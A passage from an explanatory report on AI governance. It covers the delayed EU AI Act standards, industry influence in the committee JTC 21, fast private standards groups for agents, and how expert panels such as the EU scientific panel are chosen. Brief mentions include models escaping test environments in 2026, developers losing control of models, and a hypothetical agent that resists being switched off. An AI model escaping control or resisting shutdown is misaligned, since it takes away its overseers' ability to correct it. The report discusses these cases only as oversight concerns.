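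JTC 21 organises its work by legal requirement, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Its standards will cover an agent that screens job applicants, but normally not one that arranges meetings, however capable it is.

### Why the AI Act's standards are late

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. On the blog adamleonsmith, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that had no counterpart in existing international work.

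One dispute alone took up more than a year. Large American technology companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system, according to an expert quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). That would have suited companies that already followed the standard elsewhere. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself and manages risks to itself, while the Act regulates products and the risks they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still be evidence of good management, but it doesn't prove compliance with the Act.

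In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates. The law firm CMS reports that critics argued a smaller group and a shorter process would weaken consensus. They have a point, since the experts already active were mostly those whose employers could afford to fund their participation.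 But without standards, every company would have had to interpret the Act alone, which would have been hardest for small companies.

The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Another cause was that member states were still setting up their supervisory authorities in October, according to Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant quoted in Report.az's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

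A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect until the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission plans to review the AI standards with its own staff instead of the outside consultants it has often relied on. If it finds a standard inadequate, it can consider writing "common specifications" to replace it. A company planning for December 2027 should therefore allow for a gap between when a standard is published and when following it offers legal protection.

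### Counting the people at the table

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to make one. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and checked conference profiles and similar pages. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
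| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The 55% figure combines companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees, and all four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

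The European Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check the response rate or the categories.

Both counts could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because clients may pay them to take a position. The questionnaire may have let self-employed consultants answer "independent", which could explain why industry has a majority in one survey and not in the other. Companies alone make up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list.

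The list is also incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at over 200. If it was exactly 200 and the 57 missing people all came from outside industry, the combined share of companies and consultancies would fall to 39%. If they all came from industry, it would rise to about 68%. Some kinds of member probably advertise their role more than others, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think so. A consultant who mentions JTC 21 on LinkedIn may win clients, while a civil servant gains very little. Corporate Europe Observatory also couldn't confirm everyone's membership.

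Official lists from the national committees, which decide how each country votes, are better evidence than figures that depend on who uses LinkedIn. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the seats on the French AI committee and civil society holds 4%. In Britain, two of 89 members come from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of 52 come from industry.

But a head count can't measure influence. One official on a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same manager. A company with offices in several countries can join more than one national committee, so it may persuade multiple delegations before the European meeting begins. Microsoft employees regularly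 headed at least three delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they can also help shape it.

An employer's name also doesn't show what someone argued for. A Norwegian member of JTC 21 disclosed both the committee role and a business advising companies in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*. The member urged clients to keep preparing despite the postponement. That advice may well be right, but it also creates work for consultants, which readers could take into account only because of the disclosure.

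The committee's secretariat didn't answer the campaigners' request for a list of members. Its then chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted in an interview that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits. CEN and CENELEC later defended their openness in a statement attached to the Commission's reply to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They cited a public website, a LinkedIn group, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and the public enquiry, and said they had gone beyond their usual practice. None of this reveals whom the experts work for, and even the Commission's officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

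Corporate Europe Observatory somewhat overstates the secrecy, though. It quotes a rule against revealing the identity or affiliation of other participants. The full rule applies when someone uses meeting information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent, so it doesn't prevent CEN and CENELEC from asking members for permission to publish their names and employers.

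The Commission defends industry's role by pointing out that standards need people who know how the products work, and that companies will be the main users. These are good reasons for involving companies, but they don't explain why the public shouldn't know which companies are involved.

### The price of a seat

Most national bodies charge for membership, and experts usually pay for their own travel. The time required is a larger burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC says that collecting feedback while taking part in the meetings is a full-time job. Someone from another nonprofit waited nine months to get access to the documents. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, also found that participation was uneven, with smaller companies at a disadvantage.

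EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standards work, but not to vote, on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The EU funds their work on standards for every subject, from toys to lifts. This funding averages about €1.65 million a year for the small-business group, €1.37 million for the consumer group, €833,000 for the environmental group and €366,000 for the workers' group, ETUC. These budgets would be modest for a company that sends several engineers to each committee.

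A small organisation can still have influence if it chooses carefully where to take part. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for JTC 21's standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The consumer group has experts in every working group.

Those who can't join can still comment during the public enquiry and, according to ETUC's newsletter, needn't be members of their national body to do so. This is the easiest way to take part, but it comes late. By then the experts have argued about the text for months or years, so a proposal to correct a paragraph is more likely to be accepted than one to change the approach.

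### The right to read a harmonised standard

Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts. This became a legal problem once European courts began to treat harmonised standards as law. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor how the standards bodies write them. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. When it refused, they argued that people should not have to pay to read the law.

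On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled for the nonprofits. It found that the public interest in disclosing the standards outweighed the commercial interests of the bodies that sell them.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so drafts, agendas and minutes can stay confidential. In February 2026 the Commission hadn't yet cited any standard for the AI Act, so the ruling didn't help anyone who wanted to see JTC 21's drafts.

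Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who wrote to the Commission in April. In the letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission therefore can't claim that the Court has settled the question.

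On 25 November, Anjinho decided that there had been no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. These don't bind the Commission, which treats the standards bodies' internal rules as a matter for those bodies. Any change will probably come too late for the drafts now under way.

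### An OWASP list beside an ISO standard

OWASP, the community of software security specialists, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It has no formal proposal stage. The nearest equivalent is February 2025, when its volunteers published the catalogue of threats on which the list builds. This timeline compares the list with an imaginary ISO/IEC standard proposed in the same month, which uses all the time that the 2026 rules allow without an extension:

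| Month | OWASP's list | The ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (February 2025) | Volunteers publish the catalogue of threats | National bodies start voting on the proposal |
| 3 (May 2025) | Drafting and review | The committee accepts the project and calls for experts |
| 6 (August 2025) | Drafting and review | The working group holds its first meeting |
| 10 (December 2025) | Publication | The experts discuss a working draft |
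| 33 (November 2027) | In use | Last date for starting the enquiry |
| 39 (May 2028) | In use | Last date for reaching the approval stage |
| 45 (November 2028) | In use | Publication |

If every stage runs its default length, the votes and comment periods alone take 38 weeks, nearly as long as OWASP needed for the whole step from catalogue to list. A committee in a hurry could finish much sooner. OWASP describes its list as the result of more than a year's research, so a generous count would add a few months to OWASP's total.

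A list of risks helps a security team decide where to look, and a mistake in it does little harm because the volunteers can correct it in the next edition. A standard with requirements has to be precise enough for an auditor to apply and acceptable to dozens of countries, some of which will write it into contracts or law. An organisation deploying agents now can use the list to find its main risks, but it can't show a regulator a certificate of compliance with the list.

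### Who runs the faster groups

Looser rules save time mainly because fewer people have to agree. They also make it more important to know who those people are. The four best-known groups that write for agents work quite differently:

| | Who may join | Who decides | Who pays | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Anyone, free of charge | Volunteer project leaders | Members, donors and corporate sponsors | Security vendors and consultants |
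| Coalition for Secure AI | Anyone may contribute; companies join as sponsors | A governing board of sponsors | Sponsoring companies | Sponsors that sell AI, cloud services or security |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Individuals free of charge; companies as paying members | Staff and working group leaders | Corporate members and buyers of training | The alliance, assessors and listed vendors |
| AIUC-1 | Outside experts contribute | The company that owns the standard | Investors and companies seeking certification | The company, its insurance partners and auditors |

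OWASP is the easiest to join. A security engineer can propose a change and see it in the published text, which anyone can read for free. More than 100 people contributed to the agentic list. Many of them work for security companies, which can then advertise their products as protection against the listed risks. The risks can still be real, but vendors have more reason to suggest one that software can fix than one that calls for not using an agent at all. Unlike a European standards committee, OWASP doesn't guarantee a place for consumer groups or trade unions.

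The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, began in 2024 with backing from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Contributors work in groups called workstreams and use public online repositories, so outsiders can follow changes to a text, which they can't do in JTC 21. The sponsors' board gives final approval. It approved the coalition's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* on 27 October 2025, almost a year before NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices on incidents. The framework discusses the complications that agents add and includes a playbook for attacks on their memory.

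Its appendix also lets contributors use text generated by language models as a starting point, but requires human experts to refine it over several rounds. That is sensible, although generated text can introduce plausible mistakes faster than volunteers can find them. Working quickly also lets other errors through. One page of the framework gives the date of approval as 2026, a mistake that a standards body's editors would probably have caught.

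The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit that began with guidance on cloud computing. Volunteers write its papers in working groups, and it usually invites public comments before publication. It publishes guidance on testing and securing agents and a catalogue of controls for AI, and it runs a public registry where companies list their assessments against such controls. It also sells training and professional certificates. This income lets it keep its texts free, but also gives it a reason to write guidance that people need a course to apply.

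AIUC-1 is the most commercial of the four. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, owns the standard and updates it every quarter. Outside auditors check a company's agent against it, and a certificate can help the company get insurance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this. The start-up led the report, with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers, not all of whom endorse every claim. Insurers normally set prices from years of past losses. Agents change too fast for that, because the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Insurers therefore need another way to tell a well-controlled agent from a dangerous one, and an audit against a detailed standard could provide it. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers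 founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, is an encouraging precedent.

An insurer has an incentive that OWASP's vendors lack, because it may have to pay for the damage if a dangerous agent meets its standard. This incentive is weaker when a customer buys the certificate without an insurance policy, or when another insurer covers the loss. The start-up also earns more if more companies pass, and can attract customers by making the audit easier.

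Trout and colleagues want insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. They also want governments to recognise effective private standards in their guidance or purchasing rules. If both happened, a company might be unable to sell its agent without meeting a standard such as AIUC-1, which one start-up can change every three months. Before making AIUC-1 a condition, an insurer or government agency should at least require notice of changes, published reasons for them and the option of certification under a competing standard.

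## How to choose an expert panel

National bodies and employers largely decide who works on a standard. Members of an expert panel, by contrast, are chosen for their knowledge rather than to represent an employer, so whoever picks them has a good deal of influence over the panel's advice.

The main example here is the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, whose rules and membership are public. It advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI models. The other groups in this table made different choices:

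| Group | Task | Size | Who chose the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Advise and warn | 60 | The European Commission, after an open call |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise evidence | 40 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Comment on drafts | Nominees of about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Each government or organisation |
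| UC Berkeley's agent profile | Write guidance | 6 authors, plus reviewers | A research centre |
| Safer Agentic AI working group | Write guidance | 25 | The group itself |
| MIT's Delphi survey | Rate risks | 272 | Researchers, who also accepted volunteers |

### What the panel is for

Organizers should define the panel's task first because it affects every later choice. A panel that writes guidance has to be small enough to agree on wording, while one that rates risks can be very large because its members answer separately. An advisory panel needs a range of knowledge to answer the questions it receives. A panel that issues warnings also needs access to evidence and the right to speak without being asked.

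The EU panel has both of the last two tasks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. Members can decide at any time to prepare a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a possible systemic risk from a model. An alert needs the support of a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. To request information from the model's provider, the member leading the task first needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

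These thresholds protect companies from requests based on a single member's hunch, but they also require a member who suspects a problem to persuade 19 colleagues to ask for evidence that none of them has seen.

Another weakness is that the Commission pays members only for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who prepares an alert unprompted is not paid for it. An organiser who wants early warnings should pay members for the time they spend on them, including time spent on suspicions that turn out to be wrong.

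According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The Commission's page on the panel lists these topics but gives no conclusions, so the meeting is better evidence that the panel is available than that it is influential.

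That availability is still valuable. The Commission opened its call for experts on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, almost a year later. If it had started recruiting at the same speed after the escapes from test environments in July 2026, the panel would have first met in summer 2027.

### How many members

A large panel covers more subjects and can keep working when some members are busy or have a conflict of interest. Members of a small panel each do more of the work and feel more responsible for the result. The EU regulation caps the panel at 60 members and requires the Commission to set the number for each term according to the workload and the expertise needed.

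For each task it assigns, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, after consulting the panel's chair. Forming teams of three is a sensible way to use a panel of 60, but it makes the choice of those three people at least as important as the choice of the whole panel. A reader of an opinion on an agent that resists being switched off, for example, would want to know whether anyone on the team that wrote it had tested such a system.

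### Open call or nomination

An organiser can invite applications through an open call or ask governments and institutions to nominate people. An open call allows people the organiser has never heard of to apply, and its criteria are public, so rejected applicants can compare the final list with them. But it takes time, and some of the best candidates are too busy to apply.

The EU recruited its scientific panel through an open call. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) gave applicants until 14 September 2025 to submit a CV, a declaration of interests and up to two pages on why they were applying. Qualified applicants who were not selected went on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave. Any organiser who runs an open call should keep such a list.

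Nomination suits a panel that needs the cooperation of the governments or organizations nominating its members. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate members of its advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the independent experts who write the report decide what it says. A government that has had the chance to object to a draft will find it harder to dismiss the final report as a surprise. But a nominee may present a government's policy as a scientific comment, so the writers need to be free to reject the panel's comments.

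The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI combines the two methods. Under the General Assembly resolution of August 2025 that created it, the Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. Governments therefore approve the members but don't each nominate their own. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026, although the United States voted against. Appointment by member states gives the panel a broader mandate than a research centre could have, but it also makes the choice of scientists a diplomatic matter.

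An open call is usually better for guidance on agents, because the organiser mostly lacks knowledge of how agents fail, and the people who have it are scattered. Nomination makes more sense if several governments will have to adopt the guidance.

### Which qualifications to require

The EU call required a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, along with professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. Candidates also had to show expertise in at least one of these areas:

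- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards and good practice in managing risk
- misuse and the risks of deployment
- the use of models in cyberattacks
- the security of the companies that provide models
- risks that emerge from a model's own tendencies, such as deception
- measuring the computing power used in training

None of these areas is specifically about agents, though several touch on them. The seventh, for example, includes loss of control, long-term planning and conflict between AI systems. These areas suit a panel concerned mainly with models. But national authorities, which will supervise most agents under the AI Act, can also ask the panel for help. They may want to know how a small firm should limit an agent's access to its accounts, and an expert on training computation can't tell them much about that.

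Publications are a convenient criterion because a selection committee can check them quickly and a long record is hard to fake. They also favour academics, and most of the EU panel's members work in academia. Someone who has spent years cleaning up after failed software projects may never have published anything. An organiser choosing a panel on agents could reserve some places for people who have run an agent in daily use or investigated an incident, and accept a work record from them instead of papers.

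The EU also excludes anyone who is employed by an AI provider or under contract to one, so the panel lacks current inside knowledge, which is often the most useful kind. The 2026 International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore took the opposite approach. The list of names in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes staff of Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as academics and ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The exchange also produced a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with input from leading developers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

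Each arrangement is defensible for its task. Developers' staff can explain which controls work in practice, and an exchange on research priorities has no power over their employers. The EU panel, however, may have to issue a warning about a particular company's model. If that company's employees could vote on the warning, few outsiders would trust the result.

The Commission dealt with the lost knowledge partly by creating a second body, the Advisory Forum. It includes industry, start-ups, civil society and academics, with permanent seats for some EU agencies and for standards bodies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Companies can argue their case there without sitting among the independent experts. An issuer with a smaller budget could get much of the same benefit by inviting companies to a hearing. The EU panel can also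 hold hearings, and must publish who took part and what it concluded.

### Balancing countries and disciplines

The EU's nationality rules show how quickly quotas use up places. At least four-fifths of the members must be European, which is 48 on a panel of 60. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this as 80% from "EU or EFTA" states. EFTA is a trade association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The binding regulation counts only EFTA countries that also belong to the European Economic Area, which excludes Switzerland.

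The published list includes 47 EU nationals, one Icelander and one Norwegian, for a total of 49, one more than the minimum. The other 11 members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States. Under the looser wording of the press release, the Swiss member would also count, making the total 50. The Commission could replace one departing member of the 49 with someone from elsewhere, but not two.

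Under the regulation, the panel should also have at least one and no more than three nationals from each of the 30 countries the rule covers, as long as suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. One person from each country would fill half the places. All 27 EU members have someone on the panel, and Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 countries that does not. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three.

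A fourth German applicant therefore could not join, even if they knew more about agents than anyone else on the list. But every EU government can see that experts from the largest countries don't dominate the panel, which should make its advice easier to accept. This trade-off seems reasonable with 60 places. A panel of ten would lose far too much expertise this way, and its organiser would do better to set a maximum per country without a minimum.

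Nationality is also a rough measure of perspective. The European quota would include a Lithuanian who has worked in California for 15 years but not a Canadian who has taught in Paris for as long. An organiser who wants people who know how European hospitals or local councils use agents should ask candidates about that directly.

The Commission has a softer rule for gender: when two candidates are equally qualified, it prefers the one from the underrepresented gender. Selectors rarely find two people exactly equal, so a rule like this probably has less effect than encouraging more women to apply.

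The panel has no quota for disciplines. The regulation mentions fundamental rights, equality and applied sectors "as appropriate", but in the call, rights appear only as examples within broader areas such as evaluation and misuse. A panel of this size can probably cover these subjects anyway. For a small panel on agents, the organiser could list the questions the guidance must answer and check that at least two members can answer each one, so that they can catch each other's mistakes.

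### How long members serve, and who leads them

Members of the EU panel serve for two years, and the Commission can reappoint them. Members of the UN panel serve for three years. A short term lets the organiser bring in new knowledge, which is important because a specialist in the agents of 2026 may know little about those of 2028. A longer term gives members time to learn to work together and means the organiser recruits less often.

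The terms of all 60 members of the EU panel end at the same time. The panel could lose most of its experience at once unless the Commission renews many of them. Organisers can avoid this by appointing half of the first members for one year and the rest for two, so that half the places fall vacant each year.

Usually the organiser appoints the chair, the members elect one, or the two share the decision. In the EU, the members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The chair has some influence, since the Commission consults the chair on who will do each task.

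The International AI Safety Report gives its chair more power, which helps keep a long text coherent but ties the report's reputation closely to one person. The UN panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. This is fair for a body whose members come from very unequal countries, though two leaders may take longer to decide than one.

### Whether to record dissent

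A panel can require unanimity, decide by majority vote, or publish the minority's view beside the majority's. Unanimous advice is easy to use, but members may reach it by removing every sentence that someone dislikes. A majority vote avoids this problem, but readers can't tell whether the result was 31 to 29 or 60 to 0 unless the panel publishes the count.

The EU regulation leaves the details of voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which the members adopt in agreement with the Commission's staff. These rules can include a "silence procedure", under which a text passes if nobody objects before a deadline. This saves time on routine matters but is a poor way to settle a contested opinion, because a member who missed the email counts as a supporter. The regulation's list of documents for publication includes opinions and recommendations but not vote counts or minority views.

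Recording dissent in guidance on agents is nearly always worth the extra page. Suppose eight members of a panel think a person should approve every payment an agent makes, and four think the approvers will stop reading the requests. An organisation that sees only the majority's recommendation will introduce the approvals. If it also knows the minority's reason, it can check after a month whether its staff still read what they approve.

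Some studies set out to collect disagreement. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to question experts about European AI governance in 2024. A conventional Delphi survey asks the same experts the same questions several times, showing them the group's anonymous answers between rounds and letting them revise their own. Ojanen and colleagues instead used the first round to find points of conflict, wrote new questions about them for the second, and let new people join halfway through.

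Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part in at least one round, and only 12 took part in both. Just two of the 22 people in the first round came from industry. With so few participants, the percentages are weak evidence of what European experts think in general. The method is still useful for finding out what the arguments are. For example, the participants wanted more citizen participation in AI governance but thought it unlikely to happen, which a single question about support would not have shown.

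### Experts without a public mandate

Experts can write risk-management guidance for AI agents without a government appointment. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a 67-page profile that adapts NIST's AI RMF to agents. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote it, according to PPC Land (2026).

The agent profile continued the centre's earlier work on general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a revised profile the centre issued in January 2025, listed agents among the subjects for future versions. Five of the agent profile's six authors had worked on that document, so they didn't have to learn how to write a profile or agree on a structure. They published the agent profile about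 a year later, which is roughly as long as the Commission took to appoint its panel.

The earlier team also tested its draft guidance on existing models and published the results separately. More panels should do the same, because such a test takes a few people a few weeks and shows which instructions nobody can follow.

Members of such a small team tend to think alike, particularly when most of them work at the same centre. Reviewers help, but they usually see a text after the authors have settled its approach, and the authors can decline their advice. The people affected by the guidance also had no say in who wrote it. A profile written this way can still be influential, and by August *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), a paper on agentic AI, was citing this one.

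The Safer Agentic AI working group is larger and more mixed. Kogan Page's *A blueprint for safer agentic AI adoption* describes it as 25 international experts in AI, law, ethics and safety engineering. The group published *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (Watson, Hessami and colleagues, 2024) in September 2024, well before most government texts on agents. The volume's catalogue entry names 17 people. The group may have grown since, or some members may not have wanted to sign. Readers can't tell from a headcount who is responsible for which advice, so a group like this should state who drafted, who commented and who approved the final text.

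Kogan Page also publishes *Safer Agentic AI*, a book by Watson and Hessami, two of the guidelines' authors, so it has a reason to present the group favourably. The guidelines are free to share, but their licence doesn't allow anyone to distribute an adapted version. This is inconvenient for organisations such as hospitals and banks, which would normally want to rewrite general advice for their own staff.

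### MIT's survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed a much larger group without asking it to agree on a text. They ran a conventional Delphi survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025.

The researchers recruited participants through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers could calculate a response rate only for direct invitations and recommendations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is a good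 result for such a long questionnaire.

The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were from North America or Europe, and only two were from Africa. University staff were the largest group, with 102 people. Twelve experts worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies.

Each expert chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24 and rated only those, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. The risks of several agents interacting had 109. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They rated each risk twice, first assuming that the world continues as it is and then assuming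 "pragmatic", cost-effective measures against AI risks.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks:

| Risk | Without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With them, five still exceeded 10% and none fell below 5%. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

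Someone writing guidance on agents can use these results to check that they haven't left out a risk many specialists take seriously. The results help less in deciding what to recommend, because the survey had no questions about which safeguards work. It also had no separate category for agents, and it ended more than half a year before the escapes of summer 2026.

### What agreement among experts shows

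An organisation would be unwise to ignore a view that many experts in a subject reach for different reasons. But an average can make experts appear to agree when they don't. Suppose 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 85%. The average is 21%, close to the survey's figure for dangerous capabilities, although nobody in the example believes it. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so the spread of answers is more informative than the average.

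The averages can't simply be combined either, because the 18 risks aren't independent. A single cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but the researchers warn against reading the results this way.

Experts on a danger are also not necessarily good at forecasting it. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in earlier forecasting tournaments, but those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so the gap between their estimates and the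 survey's is smaller than it looks. An organisation can reasonably trust the experts' ranking of the risks more than their percentages, though even the ranking depends on what the experts are asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

A Delphi survey can also create some of the agreement it measures. Between rounds, the participants saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. Some may have changed their minds because of a good argument, others because they saw they were in the minority. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it. A survey could distinguish persuasion from conformity by asking everyone who changes an answer to explain why.

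The definition of consensus also affects how much agreement a panel appears to reach. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to be exactly on it, though their supplement gives the second figure as 50%. A median of 5, the top of the scale, passes the 50% test automatically because more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, but a median of 3 may not pass. This may partly explain why the experts reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings for users, developers and other groups but on only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. However, the 90% test is harder to pass with a median of 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are close enough, while a median of 3 allows 2, 3 and 4. The data are public, so anyone who wants to rely on the difference between the two groups of ratings can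 recalculate it.

Agreement among experts carries least weight on questions of value. Experts should know more than other people about whether users are exposed to fraud by agents, which is a question of fact, but who ought to prevent that fraud is partly a moral and political question. One participant in the survey rejected the majority's view that developers bear most of the responsibility. The participant argued that holding knife makers more responsible than users for knife crimes would eventually lead the makers to produce only blunt knives, which would defeat the purpose of making knives. Another replied, in effect, that companies further up the chain decide which safeguards are available and what they cost. Counting the experts on each side doesn't settle this dispute, and the people who would bear the losses have as good a claim to be heard as the experts do.

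Finally, agreement between panels is weaker evidence when they share members. At least four members of the EU panel, including its chair and vice-chair, co-wrote the MIT survey, as did four of the six people who wrote the Berkeley profile. Many of the people who wrote the survey also took part in it as experts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. The field is small and these people are in demand for good reasons, but a government that finds the same warning in all of these documents may have heard it from some of the same people more than once. For an independent check, it would need to ask people who were involved in none of them.

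## How to keep an expert panel independent

The people who know AI agents best have often worked for the companies that make them, taken research money from those companies or bought their shares. Excluding everyone with such ties makes a panel less knowledgeable, but few outsiders will trust a panel whose organiser ignores the ties.

Companies, governments and the body that appointed a panel can all influence it. A panel is independent of industry if its members have nothing to gain or lose from how their advice affects AI companies. It is independent of the body that appointed it if members can contradict that body without risking their seats, pay or access to information. It is independent of governments if no state tells its members what to conclude.

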